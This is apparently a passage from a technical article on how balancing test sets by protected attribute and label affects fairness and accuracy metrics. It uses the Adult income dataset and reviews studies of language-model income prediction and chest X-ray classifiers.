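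Whether to use perceived or self-reported gender depends on the purpose of the audit. An employer who discriminates while looking at photographs reacts to perceived gender, so an audit of that process needs perceived labels. Testing whether a service works equally well for people who identify as women and as men requires asking people their gender. If researchers can ask only some of them, they can compare those answers with the recorded labels to estimate an error rate for each label.

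### Three checks, in order

1. Measure the dependence in the new table. Calculate the difference in base rates and the odds ratio, then repeat this for other recorded attributes and for common combinations of features. Compare a random sample of the attribute labels with a better source, separately for each label value.

2. Try to predict the attribute from the inputs, separately among examples with each label. For Adult, this means training one classifier to tell high-earning men from high-earning women, and another for low earners, without the sex column. Measure AUC on examples that the classifiers did not train on. If simple models fail, try a stronger one before concluding that the inputs reveal nothing. If the discarding within cells was random, this check can use the full data.

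3. Test whether the model's outputs depend on the attribute among examples with the same label. For yes-or-no decisions, compare the true and false positive rates, which is a test of equalized odds. For scores, compare the groups' whole distributions or train an attacker on the scores within each label. Report accuracy as well, because a model that gives everyone the same output passes.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) gives the third check some theoretical support for tasks in which the label causes the features. It proves that if a model's output is independent of all the biasing attributes given the label, the output doesn't depend on them through any unwanted path. The guarantee fails if some of these attributes are unrecorded. *DISCO* measures the dependence with conditional distance correlation, which can detect curved as well as straight-line relationships and works with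 several attributes at once.

A model can show a dependence in the third check without having identified anyone's sex. In the simplified version of Adult where sex affects income only through working hours, a model that selects everyone who works long hours selects 88% of high-earning men but only 56% of high-earning women. This is because a larger share of high-earning men work long hours, and balancing doesn't change the difference. Whether the difference is acceptable depends on whether the decision should take hours into account.

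### Why a readable attribute may go unused

The second check shows what a model could learn from its inputs. Researchers often run a similar test on the model's internal features, but being able to predict the attribute from those features doesn't prove that the model uses it. Suppose a network reduces an X-ray to two numbers, one tracking fluid around the lungs and the other the patient's age. If its diagnosis depends only on the first, age is easy to read from the network but doesn't affect the diagnosis. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) makes the same distinction for networks that encode age, race and sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes work on artificial brain scans in which the model used only some of the encoded signals for its main task.

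Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with chest X-rays in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They subsampled one dataset to make a biased version, in which patients with fluid around the lungs were about 11 years older on average than the others, and a balanced version, in which the two groups had about the same average age. They then compared networks from which they could predict age equally well, with an average error of about 9 years. Per decade of patient age, error rates changed by 1.6% on average for networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the biased data.

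To test whether a network uses age, Brown and colleagues change how much age information it contains. They add a second output that predicts age, and adjust training to either strengthen or suppress age information in the features that both outputs share. They train 125 networks, using 25 strengths of this adjustment with five random seeds each, and check whether networks with more age information are less fair. If age information is present but unused, changing the amount of it should not consistently change fairness.

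On the biased data, more age information was associated with less fairness (rank correlation of magnitude 0.67). The correlation was weaker on the original data (0.22) and not significant on the balanced data. The networks were about as accurate after balancing as before. Subsampling worked in this case, where the researchers had balanced the attribute that was causing the problem.

Balancing age by subsampling would probably not have made Brown and colleagues' skin-disease model fairer. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, age was easy to predict from the network, and the network missed acne more often in older patients. But changing the amount of age information in the network had no consistent effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne that looks different in older patients, too few examples of it, or less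 reliable diagnoses, and discarding younger patients with acne would not fix any of these.

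## Reading scores from a balanced test set

The power calculations used a hypothetical model that selects 60% of high earners and 8% of low earners, whatever their sex. This same model has an accuracy of 84.3% on the full Adult table and 76.0% on a test set with four equal cells. The next table shows its average scores, in percent, on the full data and on the four balanced designs. Precision is the share of selected people who are high earners, and the last column is the selection-rate gap in percentage points.

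| Test set | Accuracy | Accuracy of predicting "low" for everyone | Precision, men | Precision, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 84.3 | 76.1 | 76.6 | 47.9 | 10.1 |
| Equal cells | 76.0 | 50.0 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 0 |
| Original shares | 84.3 | 76.1 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 0 |
| Fewer high-earning men | 88.5 | 89.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Fewer low-earning women | 82.3 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 0 |

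Randomly discarding examples within a cell doesn't, on average, change the share the model gets wrong, so the cell's error rate stays unbiased. Overall accuracy can change because it weights each cell by its size. The model classifies 60% of high earners and 92% of low earners correctly, so its accuracy is 84.3% when high earners are 23.9% of the data and 76.0% when they are half.

An accuracy figure from a balanced test set means little without the base rate. The same model scores from 76.0% to 88.5% across the four balanced designs. The highest figure is the least impressive, because predicting a low income for everyone would score 89.1% on that test set.

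Precision depends on the base rate p as well:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

On the full data, the model selects about 2,215 women, of whom 1,061 are high earners. Its precision is lower for women because high earners are rarer among them, even though the model makes errors at the same rates for both sexes. Balancing removes this difference from the score, but the difference would remain for anyone who used the model on people like those in Adult.

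### Which scores carry over

| Score | After random discarding within cells |
|---|---|
| True and false positive rates for each sex, and the signed gaps between them | Same on average |
| Worst-group accuracy | Same underlying value, but small cells push the estimate down |
| Balanced accuracy or AUC within one sex | Same on average |
| Balanced accuracy or AUC for everyone together | Can change if the model treats the sexes differently |
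| Accuracy, precision, F1, selection rates and their gap | Usually change |
| Calibration | Changes |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) finds on constructed examples that, when the two error rates are fixed, accuracy, precision and F1 change with the base rate but balanced accuracy does not.

That result covers a single population. With two groups, even the overall true positive rate can change. If a model identifies 65% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women, its overall rate is 62% on Adult, where 85% of high earners are men, and 55% on a subsample with equal cells.

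The overall AUC changes for a similar reason. It compares a random high earner with a random low earner, and in Adult 33% of these comparisons pair a high-earning man with a low-earning woman, while only 9% pair a high-earning woman with a low-earning man. A model that gives men higher scores therefore gains more from the first kind of pair than it loses on the second. With equal cells, each kind makes up 25% of the pairs, so the advantage disappears.

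In the simulations of *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), accuracy was lowest when about half the examples were positive, so equal-cell test sets may often look harder than natural ones. The true positive and true negative rates also varied with the base rate, though less than precision did. Randomly subsampling a test set doesn't cause such variation for a fixed model, except by chance.

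### Calibration and thresholds

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of a high income have one. Making Adult's cells equal multiplies men's odds of a high income by 2.29 and women's by 8.15, because it discards a larger share of low earners than of high earners, especially among women. If a model is perfectly calibrated for each sex on the full data, 50% of the men and 78% of the women to whom it gives a 30% chance will be high earners in the equal-cell test set. The model would appear to underestimate everyone's chance of a high income, especially women's, although its probabilities are right for the original population.

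Dividing the odds by the same factors converts probabilities from the balanced population back to the original one. This subtracts 0.83 from men's log-odds and 2.10 from women's. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a single shift of this kind, chosen so that the average score matches the rate of positives in a small labelled sample. Joint balancing generally requires a separate shift for each group. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that such corrections work only if the original scores are meaningful as probabilities.

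For a model trained on balanced data, the correction also brings back the difference in base rates that balancing removed. An ideal model trained on equal cells gives the man and woman with a likelihood ratio of 3 a 75% chance each, and the correction changes this to 57% for the man and 27% for the woman. A developer therefore has to choose between probabilities that match the original population and predictions that ignore the difference in base rates.

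Balancing also changes the best threshold. The calibrated model is most accurate on the full data with a cut-off of 50%. On equal cells, the most accurate cut-offs are the original base rates, 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women. Someone who tuned thresholds on the balanced set and used them on the original population would select many more people than the 50% cut-off would.

The true and false positive rates at any given threshold carry over from the balanced test set to the population where people will use the model. A safer procedure is to measure these rates for each group at many thresholds, then choose a threshold based on that population's base rates and how harmful each kind of error is there. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early cancer of the oesophagus, cites earlier work identifying recalibration, the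 decision rule and performance assessment as the stages where a changed base rate matters most.

### Estimating performance where people use the model

If the cell rates carry over, so can an estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = sum over cells of (cell's share in the place of use × model's accuracy in that cell)

Suppose an organisation has equal numbers of men and women, and 20% of the men and 15% of the women are high earners. The hypothetical model would have an accuracy of 86.4% there, a precision of 65% for men and 57% for women, and a selection-rate gap of 2.6 points. None of these figures is in the first table, but they can all be calculated from the same four cell rates.

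Equivalently, one can weight each test example by its cell's share of the population where the model will be used, divided by that cell's share of the test set. If the test set has equal cells, the weights that restore Adult's proportions are 0.81 for high-earning men, 1.86 for low-earning men, 0.14 for high-earning women and 1.18 for low-earning women. The weighted estimate is less precise than one from the full data because it uses only the examples left after subsampling.

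*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how far off an uncorrected figure can be. It applied one detector to three pools, where 100%, 82% and 10.5% of examples were genuine positives. The detector's average precision in the first two pools was 95.5%, but in the third it was 18.3%. Calculating precision from the third pool's base rate and the error rates gave 17.7%. This test favours the formula, because the calculation used the true positive rate measured in the third pool. In practice, a developer would usually have to assume that rate from earlier data.

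The method fails if examples were not discarded at random within each cell. Suppose the model wrongly selects 4% of low-earning women who work part time and 12% of those who work full time. If the two groups are equally common in the original data, the overall rate is 8%. But if 80% of the low-earning women in the test set work part time, the measured rate is 5.6%. Weighting the four cells can't correct this, because the women left in the cell are not typical of those originally in it. If the test set records working hours, splitting the cell by hours and weighting the parts separately corrects the rate.

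An empty cell has no error rate to weight. If that cell makes up 3% of the people where the model is used, overall accuracy remains uncertain by 3 percentage points, and a true positive rate that depends on the cell is unknown. A nearly empty cell is little better, because the few people in it receive very large weights.

Failures are hardest to detect when the people in a cell differ between the test set and the place where the model is used. In the simplified working-hours version of Adult, 20% of women work long hours, and a model that selects everyone who works long hours identifies 56% of high-earning women. In a place where 40% of women work long hours, it would identify 77% of them. Weighting the old rates by the new base rate gives an estimated accuracy of 79% for women, but the true accuracy is 74%. The model's precision for women is 50% in both places.

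Which scores stay stable therefore depends on why the base rate differs. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) illustrates this with a model in which diseases have several groups of causes. When the mix of causes varied between populations, the true positive and true negative rates rose or fell in every scenario tested, but in one scenario the predictive values stayed the same.

Estimating performance in use from a balanced test set always requires assumptions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes an estimation tool that needs no labels from the place of use, but says the tool can't guarantee accuracy under arbitrary changes in the data. For precision in particular, the paper recommends checking estimates against a modest labelled sample when base rates differ or positives are very rare. The same check would suit estimates from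 a balanced test set.

A developer may have an unlabeled but representative sample from the place of use. In *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling*, Hauptmann and Kramer (2026) use such a sample to do the reverse of balancing. They train a classifier to tell a biased dataset from the representative one, discard the examples it most confidently classes as unrepresentative, and repeat until it does no better than guessing. They warn that correcting a few badly skewed features can distort others that were already representative. Their version gives skewed features less influence, which preserves more examples but leaves more of the skew. They tested it for training models, so its value for building test sets is less certain.

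### Why natural frequencies are not neutral

A natural test set reflects how its source collected the data, so it isn't necessarily a truer measure than a balanced one. Adult's frequencies, for example, describe American incomes in 1994. Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't settle what a difference between groups means.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model usually performs differently across groups if the groups themselves differ, even with unlimited representative data. This complicates the common practice of calculating a model's performance separately for each group and treating differences as evidence of unfairness.

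In the working-hours example, the model selects everyone with long hours, and among people with the same hours it is equally accurate for men and women. On natural data, it seems to serve men worse, because it is right about 66% of men and 82% of women. Men have lower accuracy because more of them work long hours, and half of the people with long hours have high incomes, so any prediction for that group is wrong half the time. On an equal-cell test set, accuracy is almost the same for men and women, at 71% and 72%, but the selection-rate gap is still 33 points. Neither test set shows that the model treats people with the same hours alike.

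Pfohl and colleagues ask which comparison would make such differences disappear. The table gives their answers for the best possible model, for several ways in which groups can differ. "No" means that equal performance isn't guaranteed, though it may happen by chance.

| How the groups differ | Equal after matching on features? | Equal after matching on the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Features differ, but predict the label in the same way | Yes | No |
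| Base rates differ, but people with the same label have similar features | No | Yes, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| The same features predict the label differently | No | No |
| People with the same label have different features | No | No |

A jointly balanced test set has the same label distribution in every group. Matching the labels therefore accounts for all performance differences only in the second row, an anti-causal task where base rates are the sole difference between groups. The hypothetical model behaves as it would in that case, so its gaps vanished in the first table. In the other cases, a gap on a balanced test set may reflect differences in the features as well as a fault in the model.

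Pfohl and colleagues make these comparisons without discarding data. They reweight the whole population until a chosen variable has the same distribution as in one group, then compare the result with that group's actual performance. In Adult, the hypothetical model classifies 88.5% of women and 82.3% of men correctly. Reweighting the whole population to women's base rate of 10.9% also gives an accuracy of 88.5%, so the base rate explains the entire difference. They can match on the features or the model's score instead. Their weights stay between 0 and 1, which avoids the unstable estimates that come from dividing by very small probabilities.

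Simulation results generally agreed with the theory. Pfohl and colleagues also used recent California census records to predict income and public health insurance, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. Matching on features explained more of the performance differences for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same features predict coverage differently in different groups. The causal structure of these data is unknown, so the results can't confirm which row of the table applies.

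Matching can also hide a bad model. If groups differ only in their features, a very poor model that ignores group membership passes the feature-matched comparison as easily as the best one. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using matched comparisons alongside ordinary ones. They assume that the labels are correct and that accurate prediction is fair, which excludes cases like an employer's salary model.

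Their argument is a good reason not to interpret every gap on a natural test set as discrimination, but natural frequencies still matter. An organisation that uses the hypothetical model on a population like Adult needs to know that more than half of the women it selects will be low earners, whatever the cause.

### Test sets with different amounts of dependence

Researchers can build a series of test sets in which the dependence between the protected attribute and the label varies, instead of choosing between a natural test set and a balanced one. The next table compares two models on three test sets, each with equal numbers of men and women and an overall base rate of 50%. The first model is the hypothetical one used earlier. The second favours men. Its true positive rate is 75% for men and 35% for women, and its false positive rate is 18% for men and 2% for women.

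| Base rates, men and women | Largest such set from Adult | Accuracy, same rates for both | Accuracy, favours men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 11,793 | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| 50% and 50% | 7,076 | 76.0% | 72.5% |
| 30% and 70% | 5,054 | 76.0% | 66.9% |

A researcher who used only the first test set would prefer the model that favours men. The series shows that this model's advantage depends on high incomes being more common among men. A constant score across the series is close to what Schrouff and colleagues call risk-invariance.

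For a fixed model, anyone who knows the four cell rates can calculate this whole table, so drawing the extra test sets adds no information. A series of test sets is more useful when the data come from different places, or when researchers also vary the dependence between the attribute and the label in the training data.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, did both with records from American intensive care units. The task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They subsampled each region to give men and women chosen death rates:

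| Region | Use | Men's death rate | Women's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 80% | 5% |
| West | Training | 70% | 10% |
| Northeast | Training | 60% | 15% |
| Not recorded | Validation | 30% | 30% |
| South | Test | 10% | 50% |

The method lowers a group's rate from τ to μ by dropping each positive example with probability 1 − ((1 − τ)/τ) × (μ/(1 − μ)). It raises the rate by dropping negatives, using the corresponding formula. If 9.4% of Midwestern men died, the same rate as in the region overall, raising that rate to 80% would mean discarding about 97% of the men who survived.

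A model trained in the ordinary way on the unmodified data had an AUC of 0.879 in the South. After the subsampling, its AUC was 0.766 when it didn't receive the patient's gender and 0.652 when it did. Some of this loss may come from the smaller training sets. But the further drop when the model received gender suggests that it relied on a pattern that was reversed in the test data. Seven other training methods, designed to work across different settings, did not consistently do better. Zhang and colleagues also measured the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, and found no method that improved both fairness and overall performance.

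Such extreme reversals are stress tests. A hospital where half of the women and a tenth of the men die is unrealistic, so the scores don't estimate how a model would perform in a real one.

### What to publish with a balanced benchmark

A user can interpret a balanced benchmark only if its creators explain how they made it. They should publish the model's results for each cell, along with the following:

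- The selection rule. This includes the target shares, whether the discarding within cells was random, the random seed, and a list of the examples kept. A chosen subset can make an unfair system look fair, so the creators should also state whether they fixed the rule before seeing any model's results.
- The cell counts before and after, with a summary of the other features in each cell.
- The weights that restore the source's frequencies, and the formula for calculating weights for another population.
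- Several draws made with different seeds, or the spread of scores across them. The creators should say which examples recur in every draw.
- A natural companion set from the same source. It shows what the discarding removed and lets users check the weighted estimates.

If the creators can release only one of the two test sets, the natural one is usually better, provided it includes the protected attribute. Users can draw a balanced set from it, but they can't recover the discarded examples from a balanced set. The exception is when each example is expensive to run or label, as with the budget of 512 people.

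### Representative test data under the EU AI Act

Some developers will also have a legal reason to keep a natural test set. For high-risk systems, the current text of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take into account the particular setting of use.

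An equal-cell version of Adult would probably not meet this requirement alone if the system were meant for a population like the original one. It doubles the share of high earners and removes the difference in that share between men and women, which the system would encounter in use. But the article doesn't require a random sample or define "sufficiently", and it allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirement. Using a natural test set to estimate performance and a balanced one to compare error rates therefore seems compatible with the text, and the balanced set may help show that rare groups have enough examples.

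The article also requires suitable practices for managing data, covering design choices, data preparation, assumptions about what the data represent, possible biases, and gaps in the data. Much of the documentation listed above would be relevant. For high-risk systems developed without training on data, these requirements apply only to the test data.

The obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. It left the wording on representative data unchanged. Official technical standards could eventually make "sufficiently representative" more precise, but most are still in development. As of October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared, according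 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

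## Studies that compared balanced and unbalanced test sets

Several studies have found that language models can make fair income predictions on the Adult dataset if the prompt contains well-chosen examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, suspected that these results arose because the test sets contained equal numbers of people for each combination of group and income.

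### Li and colleagues' experiment

The researchers turned each record into text and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to predict the person's income. The prompt contained either no examples or 16 from the training data. They tried to reduce bias with eight methods of choosing or altering these examples, such as taking half from each group. They tested every method on a balanced set of 512 cases and a random set of 512, repeating this three times with different seeds, for both sex and race.

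The eight methods' average selection-rate gap was 138.4% larger on random test sets than on balanced ones, and their true positive gap was 49.7% larger. The average odds difference, the mean of the true and false positive gaps, was 36.2% larger. Li and colleagues conclude that balanced test sets can make a method look much fairer than it would be in practice.

These percentages combine sex and race. The table shows them separately, in percentage points, averaged from the published figures for the eight methods. The last column comes from the study's main experiment, which tested the same methods on a random fifth of Adult, about 9,000 people.

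| Average gap | 512 balanced | 512 random | About 9,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, sex | 6.5 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Selection rate, race | 4.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| True positive rate, sex | 8.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| True positive rate, race | 7.6 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Average odds, sex | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Average odds, race | 6.1 | 10.7 | 6.6 |

The rise in the selection-rate gap is not a fluke, since the small and large random test sets agree. But most of it follows from the base rates. Writing out each group's selection rate and subtracting one from the other gives

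selection-rate gap = p × (TPR gap) + (1 − p) × (FPR gap) + J × (base-rate gap)

where p is the average of the two base rates and J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, averaged over the two groups. With equal cells, the last term is zero and J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

For example, GPT-4o-mini, given no examples, had an accuracy of 73.7% on the balanced sets for sex, so J was 0.474. Its true positive gap was 14.8 points and its false positive gap was about 13.8. The study used records without missing values, in which the base rates are 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women. The formula then predicts a selection-rate gap of 23.4 points on natural data, of which the base-rate term contributes 9.4. The reported gap was 25.8 points on the small random sets and 26.2 on the large one, compared with 14.3 on the balanced sets.

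This term averages 9.2 points for sex across the eight methods. For race, it averages 4.7 points if the study compared white people with everyone else. The actual rises were 8.5 points for sex and 6.3 points for race. The methods also told high earners from low earners about equally well on both kinds of test set. The average of their true positive and true negative rates was 73.0% on the sets balanced for sex and 73.1% on the random ones.

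The true positive gap shouldn't change on average, and for sex it fell slightly. The whole 49.7% rise came from race. Noise is a particular problem there because a random draw of 512 people includes only about 11 high earners who are not white. With so few, a method that treated both racial groups identically would still show an average absolute gap of about 12 points, compared with 5 on a balanced set.

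The main experiment supports this explanation. On about 9,000 people, the true positive gap for race was 7.0 points, close to the 7.6 on the balanced sets and far below the 16.2 on the small random sets. If we compare the balanced sets with the main experiment instead, the combined true positive gap rises by only 7%, but the selection-rate gap still rises by 143%.

Li and colleagues found a significant advantage for the balanced sets in four of six comparisons. Each comparison used 27 results per type of test set, from three runs of nine methods (the eight plus the model without examples). If all nine methods classified the same people in each run, as the design suggests, the results are closer to three independent ones than to 27.

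The study shows that these methods would produce much larger differences in selection rates on a population like Adult than on a balanced test set, but not that they make more unequal errors on natural data.

Balancing the test set does not fully explain why earlier studies were more favourable to language models. In the main experiment, traditional methods for reducing bias did better than language models across six tasks from three datasets, with selection-rate gaps 48.3% smaller, true positive gaps 59.6% smaller and accuracy 11.1% higher. Using larger models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on Adult. Fine-tuning two small language models on all the training data helped, but gave them no significant fairness advantage over the traditional methods. But the researchers never ran the traditional methods on balanced test sets, so we can't tell whether the ranking depends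 on how the test set is balanced.

### DecodingTrust and the effect of the base-rate gap

One of the earlier studies, *DECODINGTRUST* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), deliberately varied the test set. For its fairness tests, it asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict incomes for 200 people from Adult, using test sets in which the base rate for men exceeded that for women by 0, 50 or 100 percentage points.

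The next table compares their results with the formula's predictions from the balanced test set alone, assuming equal numbers of men and women and an overall base rate of 50%. Under the same assumptions, accuracy should rise by half the product of the balanced selection-rate gap and the base-rate gap.

| Model | Base-rate gap | Accuracy, reported | Accuracy, predicted | Selection-rate gap, reported | Selection-rate gap, predicted |
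|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 63.5% | – | 17 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 68.5% | 67.8% | 31 | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 73.0% | 72.0% | 46 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 72.5% | – | 21 | – |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 78.5% | 77.8% | 47 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 85.5% | 83.0% | 71 | 66 |

The predictions are close, so the two unbalanced test sets add little to the results from the balanced one. Both models predicted high incomes more often for men, even when high incomes were equally common in both sexes. Their accuracy rose with the base-rate gap because the labels increasingly matched this skew.

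Wang, Chen and colleagues interpreted GPT-4's higher accuracy and larger gaps as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On the unbalanced test sets, however, a model that made no errors would have had selection-rate gaps of 50 and 100 points, larger than GPT-4's. On the balanced set, GPT-4's gap was only 4 points larger than GPT-3.5's, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200 people.

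The most extreme test set can't measure fairness. Every man in it has a high income and every woman a low one, so two of the four combinations of sex and income are missing. The selection-rate gap therefore equals twice the accuracy, minus 1, which gives the reported 46 points for GPT-3.5 and 71 for GPT-4. The study also reports equalized odds gaps of 49 and 95 points for this set, although the women's true positive rate and the men's false positive rate are undefined. The software may have counted these missing rates as zero, in which case the reported gaps would be the men's true positive rates.

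A second experiment is more informative because the researchers kept the test set balanced, so its base rates can't explain changes in the results. They changed only the prompt, which gave each model 32 examples, again with different base-rate gaps. When the gap among the examples rose from 0 to 100 points, GPT-3.5's selection-rate gap rose from 3.3 to 12 points and GPT-4's from 10 to 28. With a 50-point gap, however, the results hardly differed from those with balanced examples, so the effect may appear only when the gap is extreme.

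### Resampling chest X-rays

Balancing can also help explain why a model makes more errors for one group. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used it in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* to re-examine reports that models more often miss disease in Black patients. They trained networks on two large American datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and studied the labels "no finding" (no disease) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs).

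Black patients accounted for 7% of the scans in CheXpert. They were on average five to eight years younger than the white and Asian patients and had pleural effusion less often, at 33% compared with 41% and 42%. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test scans with replacement to make the racial groups the same size, while controlling for age and disease prevalence. The table gives true and false positive rates in percent for white and Black patients.

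| Dataset and label | Test set | TPR, white | TPR, Black | FPR, white | FPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | Original | 79 | 84 | 20 | 23 |
| CheXpert, no finding | Resampled | 80 | 81 | 20 | 20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Original | 75 | 80 | 19 | 25 |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Resampled | 74 | 77 | 20 | 21 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Original | 77 | 71 | 21 | 16 |
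| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Resampled | 78 | 72 | 21 | 18 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Original | 84 | 79 | 22 | 15 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Resampled | 85 | 80 | 22 | 16 |

A false positive for "no finding" means that the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. Among patients with a finding in the original CheXpert test set, this happened to 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. Resampling removed this difference and reduced a 6-point difference on MIMIC-CXR to about 1 point. For pleural effusion, most of the differences remained.

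True and false positive rates don't depend on how common a disease is, so a gap in them that disappears after resampling probably means that the mix of patients within each label has changed. Age is the obvious candidate, because the network tended to associate younger patients with "no finding" and Black patients were younger. But the resampling changed several things at once, so the study can't confirm that age was responsible.

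The results for pleural effusion make the result for the "no finding" label more convincing. Both came from the same networks and datasets, with controls for the same characteristics. If resampling automatically hid racial differences, it should have hidden them for both labels.

The remaining disparity for pleural effusion is mostly a difference in scores. Black patients have lower true positive rates and lower false positive rates, which suggests that the network generally gives them lower scores. A separate threshold for each group could correct much of this. On the resampled CheXpert set, the network was also slightly worse at distinguishing Black patients with the disease from those without it, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for white patients. On MIMIC-CXR, it was slightly better for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues did not find strong evidence that the networks used race.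 They warn that some groups may have been misdiagnosed more often in the original records, which resampling can't correct.

They also tested each network on the other dataset and found similar gaps, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test sets and not from biased models. This evidence is weaker than the resampling results because Black patients were younger and had pleural effusion less often in both datasets, so both networks could have learned the same bias.

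The resampled results look more precise than they are. Only 312 scans of Black patients in the CheXpert test set had the label "no finding", and the 95% interval for their true positive rate was 80% to 88%. After resampling, the interval was 80% to 82%, because sampling with replacement had repeated the same scans and the calculation counted each copy as a separate scan. The rate fell from 84% to 81%, which is within the original interval. The fall in the false positive rate is more reliable because it is based on about 2,400 scans.

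Resampling by race also seems to have created a difference in true positive rate between the sexes. For "no finding" on CheXpert, the rate was 79% for both sexes in the original test set, but 78% for women and 82% for men in the resampled one.

Even where resampling removed the racial gap, the original figures still matter to a hospital whose patients resemble those in CheXpert, because the network will miss disease more often in its Black patients. The resampling suggests that the hospital could address this by examining how the network performs on younger patients of every race.

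### Matching people by score

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a random test set is unsuitable for measuring fairness because it contains the same bias as the training data. They propose comparing only men and women who can be matched with each other. The table shows their results for a model trained on Adult, with rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

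| Part of the test set | Share of the test set | Accuracy | TPR | True positive gap | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83 | 52 | 23 | 19 |
| Equal cells | 15 | 69 | 43 | 21 | 14 |
| Matched pairs | 19 | 91 | 50 | 3 | 0 |

The equal-cell result is a useful check on the theory. Balancing hardly changed the true positive gap, as expected, and it reduced the selection-rate gap only from 19 points to 14. Equal cells therefore don't guarantee a small gap. This model identified high-earning men much more often than high-earning women, and the balanced test set showed it. (The equal-cell row for race repeats the figures for sex exactly, presumably by mistake, so it can't serve as a second check.)

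Among the matched pairs, the gaps almost disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model treats these people fairly and that discrimination is more likely among the unmatched 81%. But the way they chose the pairs could explain the small gaps more simply.

In medical research, a propensity score is the estimated probability that a person receives a treatment, given their other characteristics. Researchers compare treated and untreated people with similar scores. The equivalent here would be the probability of being a woman, given education, occupation and so on. Matching men and women on this probability would give groups with similar backgrounds.

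The published algorithm instead fits the score to the labels, so it estimates the probability of a high income. It then pairs men and women with similar estimates. A model trained on the same labels will usually select both members of such a pair or neither, which makes the selection-rate gap close to zero by construction. Matching reduced this gap by 100% in all eight tasks tested, which came from six datasets.

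Such a test can pass a model that explicitly discriminates. Suppose a model lowers every woman's estimated chance of a high income by 10 points. A woman whose education and job suggest a 60% chance then gets 50%, and the matching pairs her with a man whose education and job suggest 50%. The model gives both of them 50%, so the test finds no gap, even though she is better qualified.

The matched people are also less likely to be high earners. The published accuracy, precision and true positive rate imply that about 13% of them are, compared with about 25% of the whole test set. This partly explains the high accuracy, because low earners are easier to classify. The result therefore describes a selected population and is weak evidence that the model is fair.

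Matching on the probability of being a woman would be more informative, because it would show whether the model treats men and women with similar backgrounds alike, at least where such pairs exist. Peng and colleagues also suggest reporting how a fairness score changes as the share of unmatched people in the test set grows, instead of a single number. With a better score for matching, this would show how much a result depends on people who have no close counterpart of the other sex.

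### Newer tests of language models

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tests how language models answer library users, using an artificial dataset balanced by design. For each attribute, it divides the largest group's share by the smallest group's share. The ratio was below 1.06 for both sex and race or ethnicity, within the study's limit of 1.5.

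A ratio close to 1 shows that the groups are almost equal in size, but they may still send different kinds of questions. If women asked mostly about literature and men about engineering, a difference in the answers might come from the subject. Giving every group the same questions would prevent this.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that widely used fairness datasets often represent groups unevenly or contain unintended patterns in their labels, which can distort conclusions about models. It recommends examining datasets as routinely as models' answers.

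### What each test set could answer

| Test set | Question it could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, random | How much would selection rates differ in a population like Adult? | By about 15 points for sex and 11 for race |
| Li and colleagues, balanced | Do the methods identify high earners equally often in each group? | Average gaps of about 8 points, partly noise, and similar on the large natural test set |
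| *DECODINGTRUST*, equal base rates | Do the models favour men when the labels don't? | Yes, by 17 and 21 points |
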